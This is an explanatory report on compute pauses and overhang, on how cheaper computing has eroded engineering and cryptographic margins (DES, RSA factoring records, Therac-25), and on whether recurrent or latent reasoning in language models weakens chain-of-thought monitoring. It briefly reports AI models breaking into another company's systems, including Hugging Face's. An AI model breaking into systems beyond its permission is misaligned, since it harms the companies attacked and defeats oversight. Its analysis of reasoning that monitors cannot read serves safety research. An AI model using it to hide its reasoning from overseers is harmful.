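This reply is weaker against the kind of pause proposed in 2026. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* followed in August with several designs. In the simplest, companies would have to use all their compute to serve outside customers. In another, at least 70% would go to customers and 25% to safety research with published results. Companies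 would still earn money from their chips, so they would have reason to buy more, and they could later use many of the same chips for training. The proposal also concedes that companies might stockpile training data during a pause and that people would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

Tom Davidson makes the strongest current version of the overhang argument in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (July 2026). He criticizes Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for an international slowdown. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the plan as a deal in which companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and openly instead of racing in secret. The deal would hold back software while letting computing capacity keep growing.

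Davidson worries most about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software, the improved systems do even better research, and so on. He estimates that compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033. If the deal collapsed then, the explosion would run about 25 times faster, and if it collapsed in 2040, about 600 times faster. More companies and countries would also have enough compute to start one. A single secret project might reach superintelligence within a week, and fear of this could tempt others to break the deal first. Anyone who broke it could immediately use all the software methods it had banned. These methods would also have been set aside, though because of the law rather than their cost.

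Defenders of Plan A have several answers:

- The deal's authors rely partly on the threat that the United States and China would destroy each other's computing centres if it failed, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. This would remove the surplus, but it is hard to know whether either government would do it.
- In a discussion on LessWrong under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one defender estimates that a secret project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading companies had before the deal. That addresses cheating while the deal holds, but not what happens after it collapses.
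- *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review that largely supports the plan, questions whether speed is the main danger. Its author expects the risk to depend on how well people understand AI alignment when the explosion starts, and a slowdown would give them longer to learn. The explosion would also not automatically run at its maximum speed, since people and AI systems would have some influence over it.

The last answer is the most important because it starts from the premise that there would be a surplus, and the only dispute is how much harm the surplus would do. It depends on safety researchers using the extra years well.

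#### Do better methods need experiments at scale?

A pause would store up less capability if researchers need large experiments to find better methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, models this by making algorithmic progress depend on compute. In the model, if compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, measured by how long they take people. They checked part of the model on two families of open language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Time horizon rose with training compute in about the same way in both, though the families used different algorithms. That supports the link between compute and capability, but it doesn't test whether less compute would slow the search for new algorithms.

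If many valuable methods need scale, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, a pause would make them harder to find. But methods researchers already know would become more valuable as the stock of chips grew, and developers could benefit from that when the pause ended.

#### What happened with other technologies?

Heninger looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where something external paused progress and rapid growth then brought it back to the old trend. He found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which hardly changed between 1939 and 1963, at first because of the Second World War. During that time, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and two years of very fast progress followed, but the record did not quite get back to its old trend, and progress soon stopped again.

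The graph for optical fibres matched the expected shape best, but the pause there had a technical cause. The next generation of cables needed three changes to work together, whereas most earlier generations had needed only one. Commenters on the LessWrong essay *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* also considered the US navy between the world wars. Something similar may have happened there, but the size of a navy depends mostly on international politics.

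Heninger also argues that a temporary ban seldom ends completely. In 1974 American biologists stopped all experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. A year later they replaced the ban with strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than they were before the ban.

This history is good evidence against expecting a full catch-up by default. It is weaker evidence about a pause in which companies keep buying AI chips to serve customers, because few of Heninger's cases had an input that kept growing at the same firms. Jet engines did keep improving, and that is the only case where something like a catch-up happened.

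#### Would the jump outweigh the delay?

Even a large jump would not by itself make a pause harmful. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* (2024) points out that a pause would be harmful only if the rebound were so fast that safety research was further behind at a given level of AI capability than it would have been without the pause. The essay argues that the delay is the direct effect and the rebound a side effect, and that no one should assume the side effect is larger without specific evidence.

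Some people have cited overhang as a reason to build AI faster, so that no hardware sits unused when powerful systems arrive. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this reason in 2023. It adds that he then rushed to build far more hardware, which would make any overhang larger. By July 2026, after AI agents had broken into another company's systems during a test, Altman was saying "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

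Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that using all the hardware would not prevent a jump. An AI that needed much of the world's compute might design algorithms so efficient that thousands of copies could run on the same chips. And if training takes far more compute than running the finished model, the end of a training run frees enough hardware to run many copies.

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency as separate reserves, each of which shrinks only if another grows. In this model, if powerful AI is close, pausing work on software efficiency can greatly raise the maximum speed of later progress, but so can increasing investment.

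### What small tests can reveal in advance

Researchers can get some warning of a crossover by testing a method at several small budgets and measuring how fast it improves. Grace gives the example of the first intercontinental missile, which the Soviet Union tested in August 1957. The missile cut a weapon's travel time between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Because it is unpowered for most of its flight, such a missile must reach about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, far faster than any aeroplane of the time. Grace argues that anyone who saw rocket speeds rising faster than aeroplane speeds could have predicted a jump once rockets had the range.

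The two invented methods show how this could work for compute. At 10⁹ operations the new method's error is 32% higher than the old one's, and at 10¹² it is 15% higher. Extending that trend puts the crossover at 10¹⁵. If each comparison could be off by 1%, the estimate ranges from about 3 × 10¹⁴ to 7 × 10¹⁵ operations. A budget that quadruples every year covers that range in a little over two years, so the estimate would still be a useful warning. If each comparison could be off by 5%, the range runs from 10¹³ to 10²⁷, which is too wide to be useful. Uneven tuning and extrapolation add more uncertainty, as they did for LSTMs and transformers.

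A threshold is harder to predict, because reinforcement learning on a model that solves one problem in a million looks useless in a small test, and so does a program that finishes 0.6% of its tasks. Researchers can track a measure that changes more smoothly, such as how often the program gets a single step right. They also need to know how much hardware people could switch to the method, since that determines how large the jump would be.

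The AI Futures Project wants auditors to measure the abilities of unreleased models. This could reveal a jump before the public sees it, but only after somebody has built the model.

A jump may also be a sign of faster progress to come. Grace found that 15 of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of those, such a change coincided with a discontinuity. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. It fits a late switch to a method that improves faster with compute, where the error drops at once and then keeps falling more steeply than before.

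## What happens to engineering and security margins when computing gets cheaper?

A safety margin is the gap between the demands a system is expected to face and the point at which it fails. Engineers design some margins deliberately, such as by making a beam twice as strong as the expected load requires. Others exist by accident, because the computing needed to remove them is still too expensive. When computing gets cheaper, an attacker can run a search that used to be out of reach, a designer can calculate more precisely and use less steel, and a manufacturer can replace a physical safeguard with software. All three have reduced margins in practice, though cheap computing has also made new ones affordable.

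### DES and the price of trying every key

In 1974 the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) was looking for an encryption method that both government and business could use. IBM submitted one, and the bureau issued it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, according to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*. DES scrambles a message with a secret 56-bit key, so there are 2⁵⁶, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶, possible keys. An attacker who can guess part of a message can try every key until one works. Trying them all at a million keys a second would take about 2,300 years.

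The bureau knew that this protection depended on the price of hardware. In 1976 NBS held a workshop on advances in computing and asked participants to design a large machine for recovering DES keys. The next year Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published an estimate that a $20 million machine could find a key in roughly a day, according to the textbook chapter *7.5 Breaking DES*. Their design had a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, and they expected the cost to fall quickly.

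The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, built such a machine in 1998, in less than a year and for less than $250,000. It tested about 88 billion keys a second and found the key to a contest message after 56 hours. This was slightly lucky, since it had covered only a quarter of the keys and an average search would have taken nearly five days. In January 1999 the same machine and almost 100,000 PCs on the internet found another key in 22 hours and 15 minutes (EFF, 1999).

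The 1998 machine cost one-eightieth as much as Diffie and Hellman's design and was about one-eleventh as fast, so a given speed had become only about seven times cheaper in 21 years. Chip prices fell much faster than that. The gap is partly because most of the 1998 machine's cost was one-time research and design, according to Rambus's site, so a second copy would have cost much less. Diffie and Hellman's cost estimate was probably also too low for 1977. But even a tenfold error would have delayed the danger by only a few years, and people used DES for more than twenty.

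Nearly all of this loss came from cheaper hardware. By the early 1990s, cryptographers had found cleverer attacks on DES, but these needed around 2⁴⁷ messages paired with their encrypted versions, far more than an attacker could normally collect, so trying every key remained the practical method, as it had been in 1977.

DES stayed in use after the problem was known. In a foreword written for the machine's publication, Diffie (1998) predicted that people would keep using DES because they had invested so much in equipment for it. NIST did not withdraw the standard until 2005.

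### The RSA records of 2026

RSA, an encryption and signature method from 1977, has a public key containing a number N, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can read the messages or forge the signatures. Trying divisors one by one takes too long for a large N, so attackers look for two different numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by N.

An attacker who wants to factor N = 1649 can start with 41² and 43², which leave remainders of 32 and 200 when divided by N. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80², so (41 × 43)² and 80² leave the same remainder. Since 41 × 43 is 114 more than N, the attacker can replace it with 114. The difference between 114 and 80 is 34, and the largest number that divides both 34 and 1649 is 17, which gives 1649 = 17 × 97.

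When N is large, most of the work goes into collecting useful remainders, a step called sieving. The attacker then solves an enormous set of equations to find which remainders multiply to give a square. The number field sieve, the best method known for large numbers, follows this plan with more elaborate arithmetic.

Researchers measure progress in factoring on a list of challenge numbers that the company RSA published in 1991. Schneier (2020), *RSA-250 Factored*, describes the 2020 record, an 829-bit number that would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years to factor. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored the 862-bit RSA-260. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to factor the 896-bit number given in Weis (2026), *RSA-896*.

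Lu used the number field sieve and existing open-source software. His main change was to move the heavy calculations to GPUs, with help from Cognition's programming agent, Devin. kjfriedo summarises Lu's technical account in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. The computation used about 4,900 GPU-days, worth around $414,000, mostly for sieving. It ended with a set of equations with 656 million rows. The main run took about two weeks because many GPUs worked at once.

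Emmanuel Thomé, who worked on the 2020 record, says in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* (Hall, 2026) that RSA-260 should take about three times as much computing as its predecessor, or 8,100 core-years with the earlier software and processors. Lu needed 13.4 GPU-years, so each GPU did the work of about 600 cores. This factor combines the GPU's greater speed with the programming that made it usable. It doesn't mean the work cost 600 times less, because a GPU costs far more than a core. Lu estimates that sieving became about ten times cheaper than with the best methods previously known to the public.

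A smaller factoring program gives a rough idea of how much newer chips alone contribute. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs* factors a 100-digit number in 3 minutes 39 seconds on a graphics card from 2018 and in 1 minute 25 seconds on one from 2025. With the same software, seven years of chip development made it about 2.6 times faster. The number is much smaller and the sieve is simpler, but the comparison suggests that moving the work to GPUs mattered more than having the newest ones. Data centres had held many suitable GPUs for years but lacked a good version of the old algorithm, which AI agents made cheaper to write.

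Software had also been improving before AI agents. The team that set the 795-bit factoring record in 2019 also set a record then for a related problem, the discrete logarithm. *RSA-240 Factored* (Schneier, 2019) quotes the team's announcement that the two computations took about 4,000 core-years in total. The team also tested its software on the kind of hardware used for the previous discrete-logarithm record. On that hardware, the new 795-bit computation would have taken 25% less time than the previous 768-bit one.

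### What the records mean for 1024-bit keys

RSA-896 took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*. The usual formula for the work of a number field sieve is

exp(1.923 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one, or 900 GPU-years. At roughly $3.50 per GPU-hour, the price implied by Lu's estimate, that would cost about $28 million. An organisation with 10,000 GPUs could finish in a little over a month. The formula leaves out memory and communication between machines, which become harder to manage as the numbers grow, so the real figure could be a few times higher.

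A commenter on Schneier's 2020 post put the cost of factoring a 1024-bit key at "many millions of dollars". That is still true at market prices, but many more organisations now own the hardware. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that Weis used idle GPUs and concluded that many organisations with data-centre GPUs could now attack 1024-bit keys. Running idle GPUs uses electricity, but their owners have already paid for the hardware, so a security estimate based on rental prices can overstate how safe a key is.

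In November 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents found two ways to make attacks on 1024-bit RSA cheaper, one for forging signatures and one for factoring keys (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) reports that computing costs fell by a factor of 3.5 and that forging one signature takes four billion requests. If those requests have to go to the device that holds the key, the device's owner has a good chance of noticing them.

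The official replacement came well before the public attack, unlike with DES. NIST stopped approving 1024-bit keys for new signatures at the end of 2013, and 2048 bits became the normal minimum. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a monitoring site, estimates that a 2048-bit key is about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896. The 2026 records therefore mainly endanger old equipment that people never updated. A future mathematical discovery or a large quantum computer could make the formula irrelevant, but the records are not evidence about either.

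### The roof of the Hartford Civic Center

When computing gets cheaper, designers may also be tempted to remove a margin themselves. Early on 18 January 1978, the five-year-old roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut fell onto empty seats during a snowstorm, a few hours after about 5,000 people had left a basketball game there.

The roof was a space frame, a three-dimensional grid of steel bars measuring 300 by 360 feet and resting on four supports. Calculating the force in every bar by hand would have taken far too long, so the engineers used a computer. They told the city that this would save about half a million dollars in construction. Because they knew the forces more precisely, the roof was supposed to be strong enough with less steel.

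A slender bar under compression usually fails by buckling, which means that it suddenly bows sideways. For an ideal bar, the load at which this happens is

P = π²EI/L²

Here E is the stiffness of the steel, I depends on the shape of the bar's cross-section, and L is the length between the points where the bar is held in place. The designers assumed that braces held the 30-foot bars in the top layer at their midpoints, making L 15 feet. Along the outer edges, the braces did not stop the midpoints from moving sideways, so L was 30 feet and, by the formula, those bars could carry only a quarter of the assumed load.

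Lev Zetlin Associates, the engineering firm that investigated for the city, reported in 1978 that the outer top bars were overloaded by 852% on the east and west sides and by 213% on the north and south sides. The design engineers had also underestimated the roof's weight by about 20%. The firm believed the roof had begun to fail as soon as it was in place. Bars that buckled shifted their load to neighbouring bars, until snow added more than the remaining bars could carry.

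Other investigators disagreed about how the failure began. The firm Loomis and Loomis agreed that there were gross design errors, but thought the bars, which had a cross-shaped section, had twisted instead of bowing sideways. Hannskarl Bandel, a consultant for the architect's insurer, blamed a weld near the scoreboard.

If Zetlin's account is right, the fault lay in the assumptions rather than the computer. The program calculated the forces in a roof with effective braces, but the builders put up a roof without them. The thinner margin cannot be the whole explanation either, since doubling the strength of every bar would not have made up for an overload of 852%. More worryingly, the engineers dismissed evidence that the model was wrong. After workers had assembled the frame on the ground and lifted it, it sagged about twice as much as the computer had predicted. When people raised this with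 the engineers, they replied that such differences between theory and practice were to be expected.

The calculation can also be wrong. In August 1991 the concrete base of the Sleipner A oil platform sank in a Norwegian fjord during a test. The designers had divided the structure into blocks for computer analysis, but the blocks were too coarse at some critical joints. The program therefore underestimated the shear forces there by 47%, and the walls were too weak. A better analysis after the accident predicted failure at a depth of 62 metres, close to the 65 metres at which the base had failed. An accurate analysis would have been affordable, but somebody still had to check the results.

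### Therac-25: the missing interlocks

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987, and at least three died as a result. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed what happened in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. For electrons, it used a weak beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For X-rays, it used a beam about 100 times stronger, which could kill a patient unless a metal target and a filter were in the way to reduce the dose to a safe level. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment.

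On the earlier Therac-20, separate circuits and mechanical interlocks kept the beam off if the turntable was in the wrong position. AECL left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on the computer that already controlled the machine to make the checks.

In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. She finished editing within the eight seconds the machine took to set its magnets. One part of the program registered the change and another did not, so the machine combined the X-ray beam with the electron equipment. The patient received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of 180. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the operators' manual did not explain. The same thing happened to another patient in Tyler three weeks later.

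A different error caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The program used a variable to record whether it still had to check the equipment's position, and any value except zero meant that it did. Instead of setting the variable to 1, the program added 1 on every pass. The variable could hold values only up to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed a button at that moment, the beam could come on with nothing in its path.

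The best evidence that the interlocks mattered comes from the older Therac-20. After the Tyler accidents, a physicist at the University of Chicago found that its software contained the same editing error. When students there typed in unusual combinations of settings, the machine sometimes blew fuses or tripped its circuit breakers, but nobody received an overdose. Because nobody had realised that the hardware was preventing harm from software errors, the Therac-20's good record seemed to show that the program was reliable.

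AECL's 1983 safety analysis made this harder to see because it left out programming errors, reasoning that testing had reduced them and that software does not wear out. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, without explaining where the number came from. Leveson and Turner argue that fixing one error after another is not enough, because a complex program will always have more. The eventual repairs included independent hardware that could shut off the beam.

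This design was possible because computers had become cheap enough to put in a medical machine. That did not make the interlocks more expensive, so AECL could have included both the computer and the interlocks.

### Aircraft that need a computer to fly

Aircraft designers gave up a natural margin with much better results. An ordinary aeroplane is stable in the same way as a dart: if a gust pushes the nose up, air pressure on the wings and tail pushes it down again. The designer's measure of this is the static margin,

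(x_np − x_cg) / c

Here x_cg is the position of the centre of gravity, and x_np is where the centre of gravity would have to be for the aircraft, once tipped, to neither return nor tip further. Both are distances back from the nose, and c is the average width of the wing from front to back. A positive value means the aircraft is stable.

The tail of a naturally stable aircraft usually has to push down to keep the aircraft level, and the wing has to carry that extra load. The F-16 fighter, which first flew in 1974, had little or no natural stability at subsonic speeds. This reduced its drag and let it turn more sharply. Four electronic channels measured its motion and moved its control surfaces, and the aircraft could keep flying if some of the channels failed.

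NASA's experimental X-29, which first flew in 1984, went much further, with a static margin of about −35%. A disturbance to its nose would double in roughly 0.15 seconds, or grow about a hundredfold in a second, far too quickly for a pilot to correct. Three digital computers, each with an analogue backup, adjusted the controls up to 40 times a second. The two X-29s made more than 400 flights, and neither was lost.

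Redundant computers protect against a broken part, but not against a mistake that all of them share. Sweden's Gripen fighter, which is also naturally unstable, crashed in 1989 and 1993 because of problems in how its control software responded to large or rapid movements of the stick. Its redundant computers were all following the same faulty rules, and the designers had to change the software.

The designers of these aircraft treated the computers as a part that must not fail, as they would a wing, while AECL treated the Therac-25's software as a convenience even though it had taken over a safety job. Aircraft software also had errors, but the designers gave the computers backups, tested them in simulators and test flights, and put a pilot with an ejection seat on board.

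### Safety that cheap computing pays for

Longer keys add the most security for the extra computing they require. In 2001 NIST adopted a successor to DES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. A machine that could try every DES key in one second would need about 150 trillion years to try every 128-bit key. Moving from 128 to 256 bits increases the number of scrambling rounds from 10 to 14, so the user does about 40% more work while the attacker's search grows by a factor of 2¹²⁸. The tradeoff is less favorable for RSA, but still good. Doubling the key from 1024 to 2048 bits multiplies the work of signing by up to eight, while by the formula above it makes factoring about a billion times harder.

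Passwords don't have this advantage. Websites store a scrambled version of each password, called a hash, so that a thief who steals the list has to guess passwords and hash each guess. In 1999 Niels Provos and David Mazières described bcrypt, a hashing method with a setting for how much work each hash takes, in *A Future-Adaptable Password Scheme*. Raising the setting by one doubles the work. As computers get faster, the website can raise the setting and keep login times about the same.

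Suppose a password is eight random lower-case letters, which gives about 209 billion possibilities. With a fast hash, an attacker who can test 10 billion guesses a second needs at most 21 seconds. If the website slows the hash until the attacker can test only 100,000 a second, the search takes up to 24 days. But each doubling of the work per guess also doubles the website's work to check a login, so the website can only keep pace with faster hardware, and only if somebody remembers to change the setting. An attacker with GPUs may also gain more from new hardware than a website with ordinary processors. Later methods such as scrypt and Argon2 therefore also use a lot of memory, which makes it harder to run many guesses at once on a GPU.

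Programs written in C or C++ can read or write past the end of a block of memory, and attackers often exploit such errors to take over a computer. A program can prevent many of these errors by checking every memory access as it runs, but programmers long considered such checks too slow. *AddressSanitizer* (2012), by Konstantin Serebryany and colleagues at Google, introduced a tool that performs them. The tool slowed programs by 73% on average and more than tripled their memory use. That was too much for most finished products but acceptable for testing, where the tool found 300 previously unknown errors in the Chromium browser.

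In 2024 Google reported that it had turned on simpler checks in most of its own server software, which slowed the software by an average of 0.3%. The checks uncovered more than 1,000 errors. The slowdown was so small partly because compilers had become better at removing checks that could never fail, so much of the improvement here also came from better software. The simpler checks miss some errors that AddressSanitizer catches, such as the use of memory after a program has released it.

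### What separates the good outcomes from the bad

It helps to know that a security margin depends on computing being expensive, but DES shows that this knowledge doesn't ensure a timely replacement. Diffie and Hellman estimated the cost of breaking DES in 1977, yet it stayed in use after it had become unsafe because replacing it was expensive and nobody had to do so by a fixed date. The 1024-bit RSA keys did less harm because NIST set a deadline for replacing them years before anyone could publicly factor one. Bcrypt has an adjustable setting that makes it easy to restore the margin, but someone still has to change it.

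When designers remove a margin themselves, the most important factor seems to be whether something independent can reveal or contain a mistake. The Therac-20 had interlocks that worked even when its program was wrong. The Hartford engineers had a measurement that contradicted their model but did not act on it. X-29 engineers could compare their predictions with test flights before anyone depended on the aircraft. The Gripen crashes showed that a backup is much less useful when it shares the original's assumptions.

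These cases can't show how often cheap computing makes engineering more dangerous, because they are well known and accidents attract more investigators than margins that shrank without harm. They suggest that a margin nobody designed is the easiest to lose, because no one is responsible for it and no test covers it. When better CT reconstruction tempted hospitals to cut radiation doses too far, they could at least measure the dose. It is less clear who would notice in time if language models no longer needed to reason in readable text.

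## Does the return of recurrence in language models weaken oversight of their reasoning?

When a language model works on a hard problem, it usually writes out its steps, which a person or another AI model can read. Nobody designed this safeguard. It came from a change in 2017, when researchers at Google removed recurrence to speed up training, and Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, attributes it to luck. Developers are now bringing back some of that recurrence, which could let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

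### How faster training made reasoning readable

Suppose a network has 60 layers and a training text has 4,000 tokens. Even if the computer overlaps the work of different layers, a recurrent network needs about 4,060 sequential stages. A transformer needs only 60, because each layer handles all 4,000 tokens at once. Recurrent networks therefore lost to transformers because they took longer to train, even though attention requires more operations on a long text.

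During training, a transformer can process all the tokens at once only because the whole text already exists. When it generates text, it has to finish each token before starting the next. Information moves up through the layers and forward from earlier tokens, but never from a higher layer back down to a lower one, except through the token the model has just generated. A calculation that needs more sequential steps than the layers provide therefore has to pass partly through the generated text.

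In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude that models have to think out loud on sufficiently hard tasks. They call this a fragile opportunity for safety and ask developers to consider how their design decisions affect it. Chains of thought grew longer when developers began to reward correct final answers with reinforcement learning, so there was more reasoning to monitor.

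Developers now commonly use one AI model to check another's actions and written reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Written reasoning has already helped people do this. In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*.

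### Opaque serial depth

The number of layers is a crude measure of how much a model can compute between readable steps, because people disagree about what counts as a layer. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind propose a more exact measure, opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a step that people can read. They break the network into simple operations on one or two numbers, such as adding or applying a nonlinear function, and count the operations in the longest chain.

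Their small example has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- A unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a nonlinear function, which takes 2 steps.
- A unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights, all at the same time, in 1 step. It adds the products in pairs in 2 steps and applies the function in 1, for a total of 4.
- The output unit multiplies in 1 step and adds in 2, for a total of 3.

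The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Suppose the network runs five times, with each output becoming the next input. The opaque serial depth is still 9 if people can read each output, but 45 if they can't.

Strictly, the definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. The limit on size rules out a giant table listing the answer to every possible input. Nobody knows a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper limits on its depth. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, these range from 4,490 steps for the version with 1 billion parameters to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The limit is only 2.6 times as high for a model 27 times as large. Doubling the length of the text adds just 20 steps to the largest model's limit.

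The result depends on which steps count as readable. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a fairly permissive rule. A step counts if it produces tokens whose meanings the model first learned from human text, code or images, and if no later change to the design makes those tokens encode something else. The rule allows ordinary reinforcement learning, even if it makes the writing hard to follow. This makes the measure easy to apply, but a model could have a low depth and still write text that nobody understands.

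Depth measures how much unwritten reasoning a design permits, and a model may do less than that. Redwood finds that open models have not become much deeper in recent years, although models have become much better at answering without written steps. Models must have learned to make better use of roughly the same depth.

### Three kinds of recurrence

Recurrence can return along the text, from token to token, as in the networks that the transformer replaced. Kimi-K3, an open model, has recurrent layers called Gated DeltaNets, and Redwood considers the extra depth they add somewhat concerning. But these layers update their state by a linear rule, so a computer can combine the updates in pairs, as it can when adding a long list of numbers. This lets the layers train in parallel and keeps their depth from growing by a step for every token. An LSTM's depth does grow by a step for every token, because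 its update is not linear.

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, sends its internal state through the same layers more than once before it produces a token. Two passes through 60 layers are as deep as one pass through 120. During training, each pass can still process all the tokens of a text together. Older recurrent networks were slow to train because they had to process tokens one after another.

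The design that worries safety researchers most is continuous latent reasoning, in which the model feeds its final internal state back in as its next input, where a written token would normally go. It can do this many times before it writes anything. Researchers call reasoning in such unreadable states "neuralese".

Redwood gives an approximate formula for the depth of an ordinary transformer:

layers × (4 log₂ *width* + log₂ *length* + 17)

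Here *width* is the number of values in the internal state for each token, *length* is the number of tokens, and both logarithms are rounded up. For 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a length of 131,072, the depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. The table shows what different kinds of recurrence would do to it:

| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 5,160 |
| Looped, 2 passes | 10,320 |
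| Looped, 16 passes | 82,560 |
| Latent reasoning, 1,000 steps | 5,160,000 |
| Unreadable memory that the model keeps rewriting | No fixed limit |

By Redwood's count, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Looping twice would therefore keep this model within the usual range, but 1,000 steps of latent reasoning would make it about 300 times as deep as the deepest of those open models.

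Latent reasoning also brings back the old training problem, since each step needs the result of the one before. This slows training, which still gives developers some reason to avoid the most opaque designs. That reason is weaker during reinforcement learning, when the model already has to write its practice solutions one token at a time.

### Did cheap computing bring looping back?

Looping saves memory but doesn't reduce arithmetic. At two operations per parameter, a model with 50 billion parameters needs 10¹¹ operations per token with one pass and 2 × 10¹¹ with two. The computing needed for training also roughly doubles. Kahn describes the method as a way to use less computing for each prompt, which is possible only if the looped model replaces a larger one or writes fewer tokens. A model that makes two passes instead of one uses the same amount of computing if it writes half as many tokens.

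The idea is almost as old as the transformer. Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues described a looped version, the Universal Transformer, in 2018. It did not catch on in large models. The cost of compute may have been one reason, since a developer with twice as much compute could use it for more parameters or more text instead.

A general surplus of compute probably doesn't explain recurrence's return. Compute was scarce for most of 2026, and Kahn links recurrence's commercial appeal to businesses' complaints about the price of advanced models. The shortage of training text may have helped, because looping uses more compute on each token without adding parameters, but this is a guess.

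Better training methods are a more plausible explanation. Each extra pass weakens or distorts the training signal on its way back, as extra layers did in early deep networks. In 2025 Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. They varied the number of passes at random and sent the training signal back through only the last eight, which limited memory use. No one has published a figure for how much looping improves a leading commercial model, so looping doesn't yet meet the conditions for a method revived by cheap computing.

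### What is known about Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra, a model it was about to release. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, notes that the report relied on an anonymous person with knowledge of Astra's development. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on LessWrong, quotes The Information as saying that the loss of visible reasoning wasn't necessarily a significant issue with Astra. The concern was what would happen if developers took the technique further.

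OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on social media about four hours later. He wrote that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra used recurrence. Kahn reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

OpenAI released Astra two days after the report. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but does not mention architecture. OpenAI's chief scientist has given a rough limit on depth, but the account of how Astra works comes mainly from the press.

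Pachocki's limit is reassuring but hard to check, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture. If he measured depth in a similar way to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the limit allows a model that loops about twice but rules out long latent reasoning. Even two loops would be a large change, since Redwood estimates that doubling depth this way is equivalent to years of the usual growth.

#### The reactions

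Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date." Greenblatt expected Astra still to depend on written reasoning, though less than earlier models, but worried more that OpenAI would keep adding recurrence until the model did nearly all its reasoning internally. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about the model itself than about other companies copying and extending the method.

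Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

Some critics softened their view after Pachocki's statement. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project called it "great news" that the increase in depth seemed minor, but still urged companies not to go further until they had much better tools for understanding models. A researcher who posts as xuan had argued from the start that looping a few times is much like adding layers, but promised to reconsider if Astra turned out to make around 100 passes per token.

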